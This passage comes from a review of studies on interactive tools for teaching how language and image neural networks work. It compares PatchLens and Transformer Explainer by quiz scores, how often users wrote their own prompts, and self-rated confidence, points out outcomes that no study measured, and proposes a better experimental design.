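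One question depended on the word "weights", which PatchLens's lessons don't use, and leaving that question out reduced the gap to 0.91. Including six people whom the team had excluded reduced the gap on the full test to 0.54. The team also gave no test beforehand and had no group without a tool, so the scores don't show how much anyone learned.

The clearest difference between the groups was that 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Many PatchLens users reused a type of question from the lessons with their own content, for example by asking the model about a pet they had supposedly mentioned earlier. PatchLens encourages this, because its lessons suggest trying your own prompt and the grid stays empty until you enter one. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place, and nine of its users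 never ran another. The PatchLens group did not score higher on average, despite writing more prompts.

### Confidence

In Zhao and colleagues' study, people who used the interactive version on language models rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards (3.77 out of 5, up from 3.56), although their scores on the topic had fallen. Readers of the PDF also became more confident. Among users of the interactive version, those who clicked more tended to gain more confidence (a correlation of 0.45). The researchers tested many correlations, so this one may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to treat clicks as a sign of learning.

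PatchLens users rated their ability to explain the material slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users did (3.45 versus 3.30 out of 5), but they answered fewer questions correctly (57% versus 67%). The difference in ratings was too small to be reliable. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. Self-ratings can therefore give some indication of who learned more from a tool, but they are a poor way to compare two tools.

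Lower confidence can be a good sign. Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues gave 13 philosophy students a workshop on the logit lens. Afterwards, the students who had been most confident at the start felt less able to explain how a language model produces text. Most of the students who finished still found something potentially interesting in the model's behaviour, so those who lost confidence had probably just noticed how much they didn't know.

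The studies closer to image networks measured understanding only by self-report. In the NeuroViz study, 19 of the 26 students who gave a clear answer said the tools had changed how transparent neural networks seemed to them. Half of the people who tried ViT-Explainer said watching the scores develop helped them see what the layers were for. Panigrahi and colleagues found no significant difference between static and interactive explanations in how well people felt they understood the model.

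### Outcomes that nobody measured

None of the studies of CNN Explainer, NeuroViz or ViT-Explainer tested what people had learned, so it is unknown whether using one of these tools makes someone better at working out a convolution on paper or explaining why changing one logit affects every probability. None of the studies included a task in which learners predicted the network's response to a new image, as researchers have done with pictures of single units.

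The studies that did use tests gave them right after a single session, so they don't show what people remember a month later, or whether someone who understands Tiny VGG finds it easier to read about InceptionV1. Most of the work on image networks also didn't include true beginners, since the participants were mainly computer science students who already knew something about the subject.

A better experiment would not be hard to design. *CNN 101* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2020), a paper on an early version of CNN Explainer, describes a plan to randomly assign undergraduates to the tool or to conventional materials such as textbooks and lecture videos, and to quiz them before and after. The later paper on CNN Explainer reported the 16 video calls instead and left a quantitative study to future work. Adding a group that reads the same explanations with still pictures would show whether running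 the network live makes a difference.
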